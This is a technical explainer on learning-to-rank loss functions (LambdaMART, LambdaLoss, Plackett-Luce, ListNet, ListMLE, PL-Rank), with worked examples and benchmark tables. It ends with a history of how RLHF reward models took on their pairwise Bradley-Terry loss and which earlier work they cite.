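LambdaMART replaces the neural network with boosted decision trees. It scores a document by summing the outputs of many small trees, which training adds one at a time. Each new tree learns to predict the current LambdaRank push on each training document. The tree sorts the documents into groups called leaves and gives every document in a leaf the same output, which is the sum of their pushes divided by a measure of how quickly those pushes would shrink as the scores change. If a leaf contained only response A from the running example, its output would be 1.458 / 0.592 ≈ 2.46. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tree would raise A's score by about 0.25.

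LambdaRank updates the network after each query, while LambdaMART chooses each tree split using documents from all queries. LambdaMART can therefore choose a split that worsens the ranking for some queries if it improves ranking overall.

LambdaMART became well known through a Yahoo competition in spring 2010. Chapelle and Chang (2011) explain in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* that the public data sets of the time were too small to support reliable conclusions, so Yahoo released data from its own search engine. The main track had 19,944 training queries, and 363 teams submitted entries. Yahoo ranked the entries by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), not NDCG. ERR models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory document. The score is the average of 1 divided by the position where the user stops, so stopping at the third result counts as one third.

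A Microsoft team led by Burges won with a score of 0.46861. The second-placed team scored 0.46786, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.262). It combined random forests, which average many decision trees, with boosted trees, apparently without any loss designed for ranking. Yahoo's own baseline, boosted trees that predicted a number for each document separately, scored 0.46201. The winning entry was only 1.4% better than this pointwise method.

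*Learning to Rank Using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models* (Burges, Svore and colleagues, 2011) describes the winner as an average of twelve models: eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank neural networks and two boosted-tree models trained with a pointwise logistic loss. The paper's results on held-out queries let us compare the component models.

| Model | ERR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART trained for NDCG | 0.462 | 0.779 |
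| LambdaMART trained for ERR | 0.461 | 0.774 |
| Boosted trees, pointwise loss | 0.455 | 0.772 |
| LambdaRank neural network trained for NDCG | 0.453 | 0.757 |

Changing the loss while keeping the trees raised NDCG by 0.007. Replacing the neural network with trees while keeping the LambdaRank rule raised it by 0.022. Adding copies of the training queries with half of the documents randomly removed raised it by another 0.008. Training for ERR instead of NDCG did not improve ERR.

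Chapelle and Chang concluded that with a flexible enough model "the choice of the loss function is of secondary importance". They suspected that many papers had found large gains from ranking losses because those papers used linear models, which can't fit everything, so it matters more which errors the loss penalizes. They also thought some of the published gains were due to chance.

### LambdaLoss

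Eight years after the challenge, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, proposed a probability model that leads to LambdaRank's rule. In their framework, the scores *s* determine a probability for each possible ordering π of the documents, and the ordering and scores together determine the probability of the observed labels *y*. The loss is

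$$-\log_2 \sum_{\pi} P(y \mid s, \pi) \, P(\pi \mid s)$$

LambdaRank can be derived by giving all the probability to the ordering produced by sorting by score, and raising each pair's Bradley-Terry probability to the power of its lambda weight. Taking the logarithm turns the power into a multiplier, which gives RankNet's loss with each pair's term multiplied by its lambda weight.

Wang and colleagues describe LambdaRank's training as a form of expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating something hidden (here the ordering) and improving the model given that estimate. They note that this algorithm provably converges to a local minimum, but the proof requires each update to account for how the new scores change the probability of each ordering. Their update for LambdaRank ignores this change because it holds the order fixed and sorts again afterward. As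 the near-tie between B and C shows, sorting again can raise the loss, so the convergence guarantee does not apply to LambdaRank. In their experiments, however, NDCG does level off as training adds trees.

While the order stays fixed, LambdaRank's loss plus a constant is provably at least as large as a measure of ranking error, which is in turn at least as large as the shortfall in NDCG. This bound can be loose. An item in tenth place loses 71% of its gain to the discount in DCG, but the measure behind LambdaRank counts a loss of 165% of its gain.

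Wang and colleagues changed the weights to get a tighter bound. Their loss, NDCG-Loss2, still multiplies by the difference in gain, but its position factor depends only on how far apart the two items are in the ranking, not on how close they are to the top. In the running example, the weight for A and B stays at 1.476, while the weight for C and D rises from 0.069 to 0.369. The ratio of the push on A and B to the push on C and D falls from 58 to 11. A loss can therefore have a tighter bound on NDCG and still emphasize the top of the list less than LambdaRank does.

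The new loss was tested on Microsoft's public data set with two boosted-tree libraries. NDCG here is calculated over the top five results and given as a percentage.

| Loss | RankLib | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART | 44.12 | 50.74 |
| NDCG-Loss2 | 44.94 | 50.08 |
| Mixture of the two | 44.82 | 51.21 |

NDCG-Loss2 beat LambdaMART in RankLib but did worse in LightGBM, where the trees were much larger. With LambdaMART's settings, it scored 98.74 on the LightGBM training queries, against 64.23 for LambdaMART, a sign of severe overfitting. Mixing the two losses avoided this and gave a small, significant gain. The difference between the libraries was several times larger than any between the losses, although the researchers tuned more settings in LightGBM.

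Two later papers have corrected the framework. To train for the top *K* positions only, the 2018 paper gave a weight of zero to pairs in which both items ranked below *K*. *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* (Jagerman, Qin and colleagues, 2022), co-written by three of the original researchers, called this an unsound heuristic. It derived weights that keep those pairs and apply a correction factor to every pair with at least one item below position *K*. With *K* = 5, the correction raised NDCG by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on all three data sets, and the gain was significant on two. *The LambdaGap Framework for Precision-Oriented Ranking* (Adàlia, Sanjuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2018 paper had also left out assumptions that the framework needs for some measures other than NDCG, and supplied a more general version that lists them.

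### When a relevant document gets the wrong push

The pushes can also work against the correct order. *LambdaRank Gradients are Incoherent* (Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando, 2023) gives the example of three documents with labels 4, 0 and 1, in that order, and almost equal scores. The second and third should trade places, but LambdaRank pushes the third down by 0.217 and the second by only 0.180, which moves them further apart. This happens because swapping the first document with the third would lower NDCG more than swapping it with the second, so LambdaRank pushes the third away from the first harder. The weight for the pair in the wrong order is too small to make up for this. The same effect pushed C down harder than D in the running example.

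The problem gets worse when training ignores pairs that are entirely below a cutoff, which many systems do to save time. In another example from Marcuzzi and colleagues, the cutoff is after first place and the most relevant document is second. That document gets an upward push from only one pair, while the less relevant document above it gets one from each of its pairs with three irrelevant documents. The first document ends up with a push of 0.152 and the second with 0.124, so training reinforces the wrong order. Their remedy, Lambda-eX, restores some of the ignored pairs. It made such cases rarer and significantly improved NDCG in tests on public data, with about the same training time.

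### LambdaRank in 2025 and 2026

The weights seem to help only a little in the boosted-tree results, but they seem to matter more for neural networks. Jagerman and colleagues trained the same network with different losses and measured NDCG over the top five results, in percent.

| Loss | Microsoft | Istella | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 45.38 | 64.77 | 69.84 |
| LambdaRank | 46.87 | 67.55 | 70.08 |
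| LambdaLoss | 47.11 | 67.62 | 70.78 |

Adding lambda weights to RankNet's loss raised NDCG by 1.5 points on Microsoft's data and 2.8 points on data from the Italian search engine Istella, but by only 0.2 points on Yahoo's. The later LambdaLoss weights added a little more, and LambdaLoss beat RankNet significantly on all three datasets.

Researchers still build on these methods. In drug discovery, a laboratory may test the top *k* candidates all at once, so their order doesn't matter. LambdaRank can train a model to pick the top *k* regardless of order, but it then gives weight only to pairs with exactly one item in the top *k*. Adàlia and colleagues instead ignore pairs whose items are within *k* positions of each other and use the rest, which gave significantly better results on three public data sets. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) replaces the change in NDCG with the change in a rank correlation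 that investors use to judge predictions of returns. *ScoreStop* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop training that also covers LambdaRank's gradients.

*LURE-RAG* (2026) uses LambdaMART to reorder documents before a language model reads them to answer a question, with labels based on how useful each document is for the answer. LambdaMART suits this task because evaluating a set of small trees takes very little computation. Rerankers that are themselves language models read the documents' text instead, and some of them, such as those in DecisionRank, also weight pairs.

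## How can a loss use a whole ranking at once?

LambdaRank uses the whole list to weight each pair, but its gradients still come from pairs. Another family of losses uses the Plackett-Luce model, which predates web search by decades, to compute the probability of an entire ranking. Training with these losses makes the labelled ranking more probable.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that when people choose one option from a set, the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is available. Under this rule, known as Luce's choice axiom, someone who is twice as likely to pick tea as coffee when those are the only drinks must still be twice as likely to do so when juice is added. Real choices can break this rule, for example when two options are nearly identical.

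If no option has zero probability, the axiom implies that each option has a fixed strength. Give one option a strength of 1, and let every other option's strength be its odds against that one. The probabilities in any set *S* must then be proportional to the strengths and add up to 1, so

$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

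The second form, which uses scores instead of strengths, is the softmax function. With scores of 1, 2, 0 and −1, A has a 23.7% chance of being chosen first, B 64.4%, C 8.7% and D 3.2%. If only A and B were available, their chances would be 26.9% and 73.1%. In both cases, B is 2.72 times as likely as A to be chosen first.

### From one choice to a full ranking

Robin Plackett extended Luce's work to rankings in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) and, as Cao, Qin and colleagues recount in *Learning to Rank* (2007), applied the method to voting results. The model builds a ranking by repeated choice. It picks the top item from the full set, removes it, picks the next item from the rest, and continues until nothing is left. The probability of the ranking $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ is therefore a product of softmax probabilities:

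$$P(y_1, \dots, y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{y_k}}}{\sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{s_{y_m}}}$$

The negative logarithm of this probability is a loss, and it splits into one term per stage.

| Stage | Correct choice | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A from A, B, C, D | 0.237 | 1.440 |
| 2 | B from B, C, D | 0.844 | 0.170 |
| 3 | C from C, D | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The fourth stage adds no loss because only D is left. The total loss is 1.923, which corresponds to a probability of 14.6% for the correct ranking. The model's own ranking, B, A, C, D, has a probability of 31.3%. Stage 1 accounts for 75% of the loss because it is the only stage where A is compared with B, which the model scores higher. After A is removed, B's high score reduces the loss.

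With two items there is only one real choice, and its probability is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \text{sigmoid}(s_A - s_B)$$

For *K* = 2, the Plackett-Luce loss is therefore the same as RankNet's. In longer lists, the probability that A ranks anywhere above B is still sigmoid(*s<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>*), whatever the other scores are.

### The gradient at each stage

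The loss at stage *k* is the logarithm of the remaining items' total strength, minus the score of the correct choice:

$$\ell_k = \log \sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{s_{y_m}} - s_{y_k}$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to an item's score is that item's softmax probability. So if $p_k(j)$ is the probability of choosing item *j* at stage *k*,

$$\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial s_j} = p_k(j) - 1 \ \text{ if } j = y_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial s_j} = p_k(j) \ \text{ for the other remaining items}$$

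| Gradient | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | −0.763 | 0.644 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Stage 2 | | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Stage 3 | | | −0.269 | 0.269 |
| Total | −0.763 | 0.488 | −0.068 | 0.343 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so A goes up, B and D go down, and C goes up slightly. Stages 1 and 2 push C down because it is compared with better responses, but stage 3 pushes it up by more. In this example, the Plackett-Luce loss widens the gap between C and D, whereas LambdaRank narrowed it.

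Each row sums to zero because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, as with Bradley-Terry. Hager and de Rijke (2023) warn in *A Brief Tutorial on Supervised Learning to Rank* that this makes the scores hard to use where their absolute values matter, as in ad auctions.

### ListNet

Cao and colleagues brought this kind of model into web search with ListNet. They objected that pairwise methods minimize errors on pairs of documents rather than errors in the ranking, and that queries with many documents dominate the training. A query with 100 documents can produce 4,950 pairs, while a query with 10 documents can produce at most 45.

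ListNet converts the labels into one probability distribution and the model's scores into another, then minimizes the cross-entropy between them. Ideally, both distributions would cover every possible ranking, but ten documents already have 3,628,800 rankings. Cao and colleagues therefore compare only the probability that each document comes first. They prove that adding up the probabilities of all the rankings with document *j* on top gives the softmax probability of *j*, so there is no need to list the rankings. The loss is

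$$L = -\sum_j P_{\text{labels}}(j) \log P_{\text{scores}}(j)$$

In the running example, the labels 3, 2, 1 and 0 give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 of coming first. The model gives them probabilities of 0.237, 0.644, 0.087 and 0.032. The gradient for each item's score is the difference between its two probabilities, so ListNet pushes A up and B down by 0.407 each and leaves C and D unchanged.

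Cao and colleagues note that ListNet's loss is equivalent to RankNet's when there are only two documents. The RankNet target is then the sigmoid of the difference in labels, which is 0.731 for labels of 3 and 2. ListNet's loss is therefore lowest when A's score is exactly one point above B's, and it penalizes a larger lead. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (Zhu and Klabjan, 2020) gives an example with two documents labelled 2 and 1. Scores of 20 and 1 rank them correctly but give a ListNet loss of 5.11, while scores of 1 and 2 rank them incorrectly and give a loss of only 1.04.

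### ListMLE

Xia, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (2008) by using the labels only to decide the correct order. Their method, ListMLE, minimizes the negative log-probability of that order under the Plackett-Luce model. The 1.923 in the running example is ListMLE's loss. ListMLE's loss always falls as the scores in a correctly ordered list move further apart.

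ListMLE is also fast to compute. A program can work up from the bottom of the list and keep a running total of the strengths, so each stage needs only one more addition. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of documents, whereas comparing distributions over all rankings takes time that grows factorially.

Xia and colleagues first tested ListMLE on artificial lists of 15 items, counting a list as correct only if every item was in the right place. ListMLE got 92.0% of the lists right. ListNet got between 76.7% and 91.7%, depending on how the researchers turned positions into label scores. The best conversion made ListNet about as accurate as ListMLE, but finding it took some trial and error.

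Another experiment compared ListMLE with two other listwise methods on OHSUMED, a collection of medical documents with 106 queries. ListMLE had the highest NDCG, and at the first position it led the second-best method, RankCosine, by more than five percentage points. Its lead over both methods was statistically significant for NDCG over the top 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 results, but not at the first position, where the measured gain was largest. The experiment did not include a pairwise method, so it doesn't show how listwise and pairwise methods compare.

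### What the consistency proof says

Xia and colleagues also proved that ListMLE is statistically consistent with a particular measure of error, meaning that minimizing the loss on unlimited data also minimizes that error. The error is 0 when the predicted order is exactly right and 1 otherwise, so minimizing ListMLE on unlimited data leads to the order that is most likely to be exactly right.

The proof assumes that the model can give the documents whatever scores minimize the loss. It also assumes that the labelled rankings are "order preserving", which means that the documents have an underlying order and, for every pair of neighbors in it, any ranking that puts the two in that order is more likely than the same ranking with the two swapped.

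Human rankings can break the second condition. Suppose 40% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, B, A. The most common order is A, B, C, but the Plackett-Luce strengths that best fit these rankings are about 0.52 for B, 0.28 for C and 0.20 for A, so ListMLE learns the order B, C, A. This may well be the better answer, since a majority of labellers agree with it on each pair of responses.

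The proof is also no reason to choose ListMLE over ListNet or RankCosine, because Xia and colleagues proved the same result for the losses behind those methods. The result doesn't carry over to NDCG either. *Position-Aware ListMLE* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) cites a proof that ListNet's loss is not consistent with NDCG. Unlike NDCG, the exact-match error counts a swap at the top of the list as no worse than one at the bottom.

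In *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking*, Xia, Liu and Li (2009) counted errors only in the top *k* positions, which is closer to what searchers need. They modified existing listwise losses to be consistent with this measure, and the modified versions ranked significantly better. But the measure still treats all of the top *k* positions as equally important.

### Grades, ties and the bottom of the list

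ListMLE uses only the order of the labels, so it ignores how far apart they are. Documents with grades of 4, 3 and 0 have the same loss as documents with grades of 4, 1 and 0, even though the second-placed document is far more useful in the first list.

Ties are also a problem, because the Plackett-Luce model needs a complete order. Xia and colleagues picked one of the correct orders at random for each query. If A and B had the same label in the running example, the loss would be 1.923 with A first and 1.161 with B first, although both orders are equally good. Search data usually has only a few grades for a long list of documents, so most orders contain many arbitrary choices.

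Zhu and Klabjan solve this by comparing each document only with documents that have lower grades. If A and B tie, the loss compares each of them with C and D, and compares C with D. They also multiply each document's loss by its DCG gain, which gives the most relevant documents the most weight.

ListMLE also gives too much weight to the bottom of the list. The model fills the list from the top down, and the loss adds up every stage with equal weight. If 1,000 documents all have the same score, the loss is 5,912, and the top ten positions contribute only 69 of that, or 1.2%.

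Lan and colleagues illustrate this with five documents and two models. A model that swaps the top two documents has a ListMLE loss of 3.21, while a model that reverses the bottom three has a loss of 4.72, even though the second model has the higher NDCG (0.99 versus 0.87). The comparison is a little unfair, because reversing three documents misorders three pairs and swapping two misorders only one. The running example is a fairer test. If the model had swapped C and D instead of A and B, with the same gaps between neighbors in its ranking, the ListMLE loss would have been 2.161 instead of 1.923. RankNet's loss is the same for both mistakes, so here ListMLE puts even less emphasis on the top than RankNet.

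Lan and colleagues fix this by multiplying the loss at each stage by a weight that decreases down the list:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha(k)\, \ell_k, \qquad \alpha(k) = 2^{K-k} - 1$$

For four responses, the weights are 7, 3, 1 and 0. The loss is now 10.90 when A and B are swapped and 5.62 when C and D are swapped. The new loss is provably consistent with a weighted count of wrongly ordered pairs, under a condition on the labels similar to the one for ListMLE. With suitable weights, that count is equivalent to a version of NDCG whose discount falls linearly down the list.

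The weighted loss improved NDCG over the top ten results by 0.95% on a public data set with an average of 700 documents per query, and by 0.54% on another with an average of 1,000. The weight roughly halves at each position, so the top ten positions have about 99.9% of the total weight and lower positions have almost no effect on training.

### Training a Plackett-Luce model on DCG

PL-Rank uses the Plackett-Luce model to train on a ranking metric. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) treats the model as a ranker that draws each ranking at random, and maximizes the average DCG of those rankings. Random rankings also let two equally good documents take turns at the top, which can make the system fairer to their publishers.

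Averaging DCG over random rankings removes the jumps that make it impossible to optimize by gradient descent. Suppose only the first position counts, so the DCG is the gain of the top response. As before, raising A's score from 1 to 1.9 doesn't change the DCG if the model sorts by score. If the model instead draws the top response at random, favoring higher scores, A's chance of coming first rises from 24% to 43%, and the average DCG rises from 3.68 to 4.53.

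The exact gradient involves every possible ranking, so training estimates it from sampled rankings. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and sorting the results produces one sample. The basic estimator makes each sampled ranking more likely in proportion to its DCG. If a ranking scores well only because of its first document, this estimator also needlessly reinforces the choice of every document below it. Oosterhuis improves on this by crediting each choice only with the DCG earned from that position down.

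PL-Rank also uses the fact that the model already gives the probability of each choice. Suppose a sampled ranking has item *d* in position *r*, and only the top *K* positions count. Let $G_k$ be the DCG that this ranking earns from position *k* down, and $v_k(d)$ the DCG that *d* alone would earn in position *k*. The upward push on *d* from that ranking is

$$\text{push}(d) = G_{r+1} + \sum_{k=1}^{\min(r,K)} p_k(d)\,\bigl(v_k(d) - G_k\bigr)$$

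The first term is the DCG from the positions below *d*. The sum is over the positions where the model could have chosen *d*. At each position, the difference between the DCG *d* would have added there and the ranking's DCG from that position on is multiplied by the probability of choosing *d*.

Suppose again that only the first position counts, and the sampled ranking has B on top. Putting A there would have earned 7 instead of 3, and A's probability was 0.237, so its push is 0.237 × 4 ≈ 0.95. This raises A's score even though B was on top, whereas the earlier estimators would raise it only after a sample with A on top. The difference matters most when there are few samples. The basic estimator needed about 1,000 samples per query to come close to its best results, and crediting each choice separately cut this to about 100. With only 10 samples, PL-Rank did better still on two of three data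 sets.

Oosterhuis trained the same neural network with each method for the same length of time and measured DCG over the top five results.

| Method | Yahoo | Microsoft | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaLoss, averaged over samples | 11.11 | 7.80 | 18.75 |
| Basic estimator | 11.03 | 8.21 | 18.75 |
| Separate credit for each choice | 11.31 | 8.33 | 19.23 |
| PL-Rank | 11.42 | 8.39 | 19.38 |

PL-Rank was significantly better than the other three methods on every data set. The LambdaLoss baseline was adapted for random rankings, so we can't infer from these results whether PL-Rank would beat LambdaLoss in an ordinary search engine that sorts by score.

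### Lists against pairs on search benchmarks

Cao and colleagues compared ListNet with RankNet, RankSVM and RankBoost on three data sets: government web pages with 50 queries, OHSUMED, and a commercial search engine's data with about 25,000 queries. They report that ListNet outperformed the pairwise methods on all three. They used a linear version of ListNet. Chapelle and Chang later argued that the choice of loss matters most for linear models, so the advantage might have been smaller with a more flexible model.

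For a broader comparison, Tax, Bockting and Hiemstra (2015) collected published results on 20 data sets in *A Cross-Benchmark Comparison of 87 Learning to Rank Methods*. For each method, they calculated the share of comparisons it won against other methods on the same data set and measure.

| Method | Comparisons won | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART | 56.9% | 109 |
| ListNet | 49.5% | 931 |
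| LambdaRank | 41.7% | 24 |
| RankNet | 38.2% | 173 |
| RankSVM | 36.5% | 888 |
| RankBoost | 33.1% | 942 |
| Linear regression | 8.3% | 771 |
| ListMLE | 1.3% | 240 |

ListNet's lead over RankSVM and RankBoost is the most reliable result here, because all three have hundreds of comparisons across many data sets. Its lead over RankNet is less certain. For NDCG over the top three results, ListNet won 45% of its comparisons and RankNet 19%, but over the top ten they were almost level, at 59.8% and 59.2%. RankNet had results on at most five data sets for any one measure, against twelve for ListNet, and the two were often compared with different methods.

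ListMLE won only 3 of its 240 comparisons, a smaller share than plain linear regression won. Tax and colleagues left out the original ListMLE paper because it reported its benchmark results only in a graph, so every ListMLE result comes from later papers by other researchers. This may partly explain the low score, since those researchers may have put less effort into tuning ListMLE than their own methods. But Lan and colleagues' results also cast doubt on ListMLE's advantage over ListNet. On both data sets, their weighted loss beat ListMLE by more than it beat ListNet, so ListNet was slightly ahead of ListMLE.

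Tax and colleagues warn that researchers may publish results mainly on the data sets where their method does well. Several methods in the survey won more than 90% of their comparisons, but many of these methods had results from only one study.

LambdaMART has the highest share in the table, but it also uses boosted trees, so the effect of its loss is hard to separate. It trains on pairs, with weights that depend on the whole list. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) still described it as the state of the art a decade after ListNet and ListMLE, and described ListNet's loss as only loosely related to NDCG.

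## Did reward models take their loss from web search?

Reward models use the same loss on pairs as RankNet, but most of the papers that developed them don't credit web search. The first paper cites work from statistics, psychology and chess ratings. A 2020 paper in the same series traces its approach to learning to rank but doesn't cite RankNet.

### Comparing clips of robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons instead of a programmed reward. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

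The reward model gives a number $\hat{r}_t$ to each moment *t* of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these numbers. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}_t^{(1)}}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}_t^{(1)} + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}_t^{(2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is the same cross-entropy as RankNet's, with a target of one half if the person called the clips equal.

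Christiano and colleagues then added an adjustment that RankNet doesn't have. They assumed a 10% chance that a person's answer was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability, plus 0.05. This makes little difference to a small error, and in the running example A's chance of beating B rises only from 0.269 to 0.292. But for a pair in the wrong order by five points, the loss falls from 5.007 to 2.88, and the push on the scores falls from 0.993 to 0.11. The reward model therefore learns little from an answer that contradicts a very confident prediction, whereas RankNet pushes hardest on such a pair. The later language model papers discussed below give their losses without this adjustment.

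The 2017 paper attributes the loss to Bradley and Terry and cites no papers on ranking web pages. It describes the loss as a special case of a choice rule from the psychologists Luce and Shepard. It also compares rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other. On the usual Elo scale, a one-point lead in reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.

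Like search engineers, the researchers had to choose between training on numbers and training on comparisons. They preferred comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than numbers. They also tested both using the true rewards, which removed human error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

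### Choosing the best of four texts

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, so the loss needed a probability for a choice among four options. If the labeller picks text *b*, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_b}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{s_i}}$$

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimizing that version would teach the model to give the preferred text a low score.

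If the labeller picks A in the running example, the loss is 1.440, which is the first stage of the Plackett-Luce loss. ListNet's loss would also be 1.440 if its target gave A all the probability.

Splitting the choice of A over B, C and D into three pairs would give a different loss. RankNet's losses for those pairs add up to 1.753, and their combined gradient on A's score has a magnitude of 1.119, compared with 0.763 for the softmax loss. The softmax loss treats the choice as one event, so the magnitude of its gradient on the winner's score can't exceed 1, while the limit for three pairs is 3.

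There is no evidence that the formula came from search, although it matches the top-one case of Plackett-Luce. Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues for the method and cite neither search ranking nor choice theory. A softmax loss over four options is also standard for a classifier with four classes, and language models use the same kind of loss to predict the next token. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2017 and 2019 papers, and the 2017 paper already cites Luce's rule, which applies to any number of options.

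### Why did the next paper return to pairs?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Labellers compared two summaries at a time, and the researchers returned to the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss.

The paper doesn't explain why it dropped the choice among four, and doesn't list this among the two changes meant to improve the labels. Those were sending labellers large batches of comparisons instead of collecting them continuously during training, and staying in closer contact with the labellers.

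Ziegler and colleagues' experience suggests a possible reason for using pairs. Their labellers often had to choose among four samples that each had some flaw, such as an inaccuracy or a missing point. Weighing different flaws made consistent labelling hard even for the researchers, and it made careless labellers hard to detect. Pairs may also have suited Stiennon and colleagues' more demanding task. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the original post. They then gave their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence, although the loss uses only which summary they preferred.

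Agreement rates are a rough check on whether pairs made the difference. Random guesses would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two, so the adjusted figures below show how far people's agreement rose above chance, as a fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | Best of four (2019) | Best of two (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Between researchers | 61% | 73% |
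| Adjusted for chance | 48% | 46% |
| Between researchers and labellers | 38% or 46% | 77% |
| Adjusted for chance | 17% or 28% | 54% |

The 2019 paper reports agreement between researchers and labellers as 46% in its main text and 38% in its appendix. With either figure, the labellers improved a lot, while the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. Better training and supervision of the labellers therefore probably mattered more than the switch to pairs. The comparison is approximate because the two projects used summaries from different models.

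### Who cites whom

Stiennon and colleagues are also the ones who credit search, writing that their reward modeling approach "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". They cite Tie-Yan Liu's 2011 book, which has the same title as the 2009 tutorial. They also cite two older papers on ranking with explicit feedback and two by Joachims and colleagues on learning from clicks.

This documents a link to search ranking but doesn't establish where the loss came from. Of the methods described earlier, the citations lead most directly to Joachims's RankSVM, which uses a hinge loss instead of the logistic loss. The logistic loss had already appeared in the 2017 paper, and Christiano led the team behind the 2020 paper. The simplest explanation is that the loss came from the earlier project and the researchers then credited an older field that had trained scoring models in the same way.

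InstructGPT's reward model uses the same loss on pairs taken from longer rankings. Ouyang and colleagues refer to the 2020 paper for the method but, unlike that paper, don't credit learning to rank.

| Paper | Labeller's task | Search ranking cited | Statistics or psychology of choice cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Compare two clips | None | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard, Elo |
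| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Pick the best of four texts | None | None |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Compare two summaries | Liu, Joachims and two earlier papers | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rank four to nine responses | None | None |

None of the four papers cites RankNet, ListNet or ListMLE. Later overviews usually start from a statistical model. Lambert derives the standard reward model loss from the Bradley-Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls that model the prevalent way to learn from pairwise comparisons.

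### A route through robotics

An older link to learning to rank comes from robotics. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) addressed tasks where a robot's goal was hard to write down as a reward. The robot demonstrated a policy (a way of choosing its actions), and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The program used these rankings to learn a function that estimated how good a policy was, then used that function to guide its search for the next policy to demonstrate. The researchers tested the method with one robot in a maze and with two interacting robots.

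*Preference-Based Policy Learning* names learning to rank and energy-based learning as its two inspirations. Energy-based learning trains a model to assign values, called energies, that are low for good configurations and high for bad ones. The same researchers extended the framework in *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a method that chooses what to ask the expert.

Christiano and colleagues say their 2017 algorithm follows the same basic approach as this 2012 paper and another from Akrour's group in 2014. The earlier papers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, while Christiano and colleagues used a neural network. They also replaced complete demonstrations with short clips, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

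A documented path connects learning to rank with the reward models behind InstructGPT. The idea of fitting a scoring function to human rankings and then searching for behavior with a high score clearly came through this path. But the 2017 paper cites Bradley and Terry for its loss, not Akrour's group.

### From translation to summarization

Ranking losses also reached text generation through machine translation, without a reward model. Statistical translation systems of the time produced many candidate translations of a sentence and scored each one with a weighted sum of features. Engineers had to tune the weights so that good translations scored highest, but MERT, a popular tuning method, could handle only a handful of weights.

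Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, solved this with what they call the pairwise approach to ranking, for which they cite the 1999 work of Herbrich and colleagues. Hopkins and May replaced MERT's optimization step with a linear classifier trained on pairs of translations. If *x* is the list of a translation's features and *w* the weights, the difference between two scores is

$$s_i - s_j = w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j = w \cdot (x_i - x_j)$$

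A classifier trained to predict which of two translations is better from the differences in their features also learns weights for scoring a single translation. An automatic measure of translation quality can provide the training labels, so tuning doesn't need new human judgments. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its loss is the same as RankNet's with a linear model. This tuning method could handle thousands of features and performed about as well as the leading alternatives.

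Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, developed a version that uses all pairs of candidate translations, and Huadong Chen and colleagues later used a listwise loss that gives extra weight to the top ranks. Translation researchers had therefore borrowed both pairwise and listwise ranking before OpenAI trained its first reward models for text.

*APRIL* (2018), a summarization system that shares its name with the robotics method, combines ranking with reinforcement learning. It first learns a ranking of possible summaries from a user's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to find a good one. There are far too many possible summaries to check the whole ranking, so its simulations evaluated it on 10,000 random summaries, after 10 or 100 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by the same group, so they knew of this line of work.

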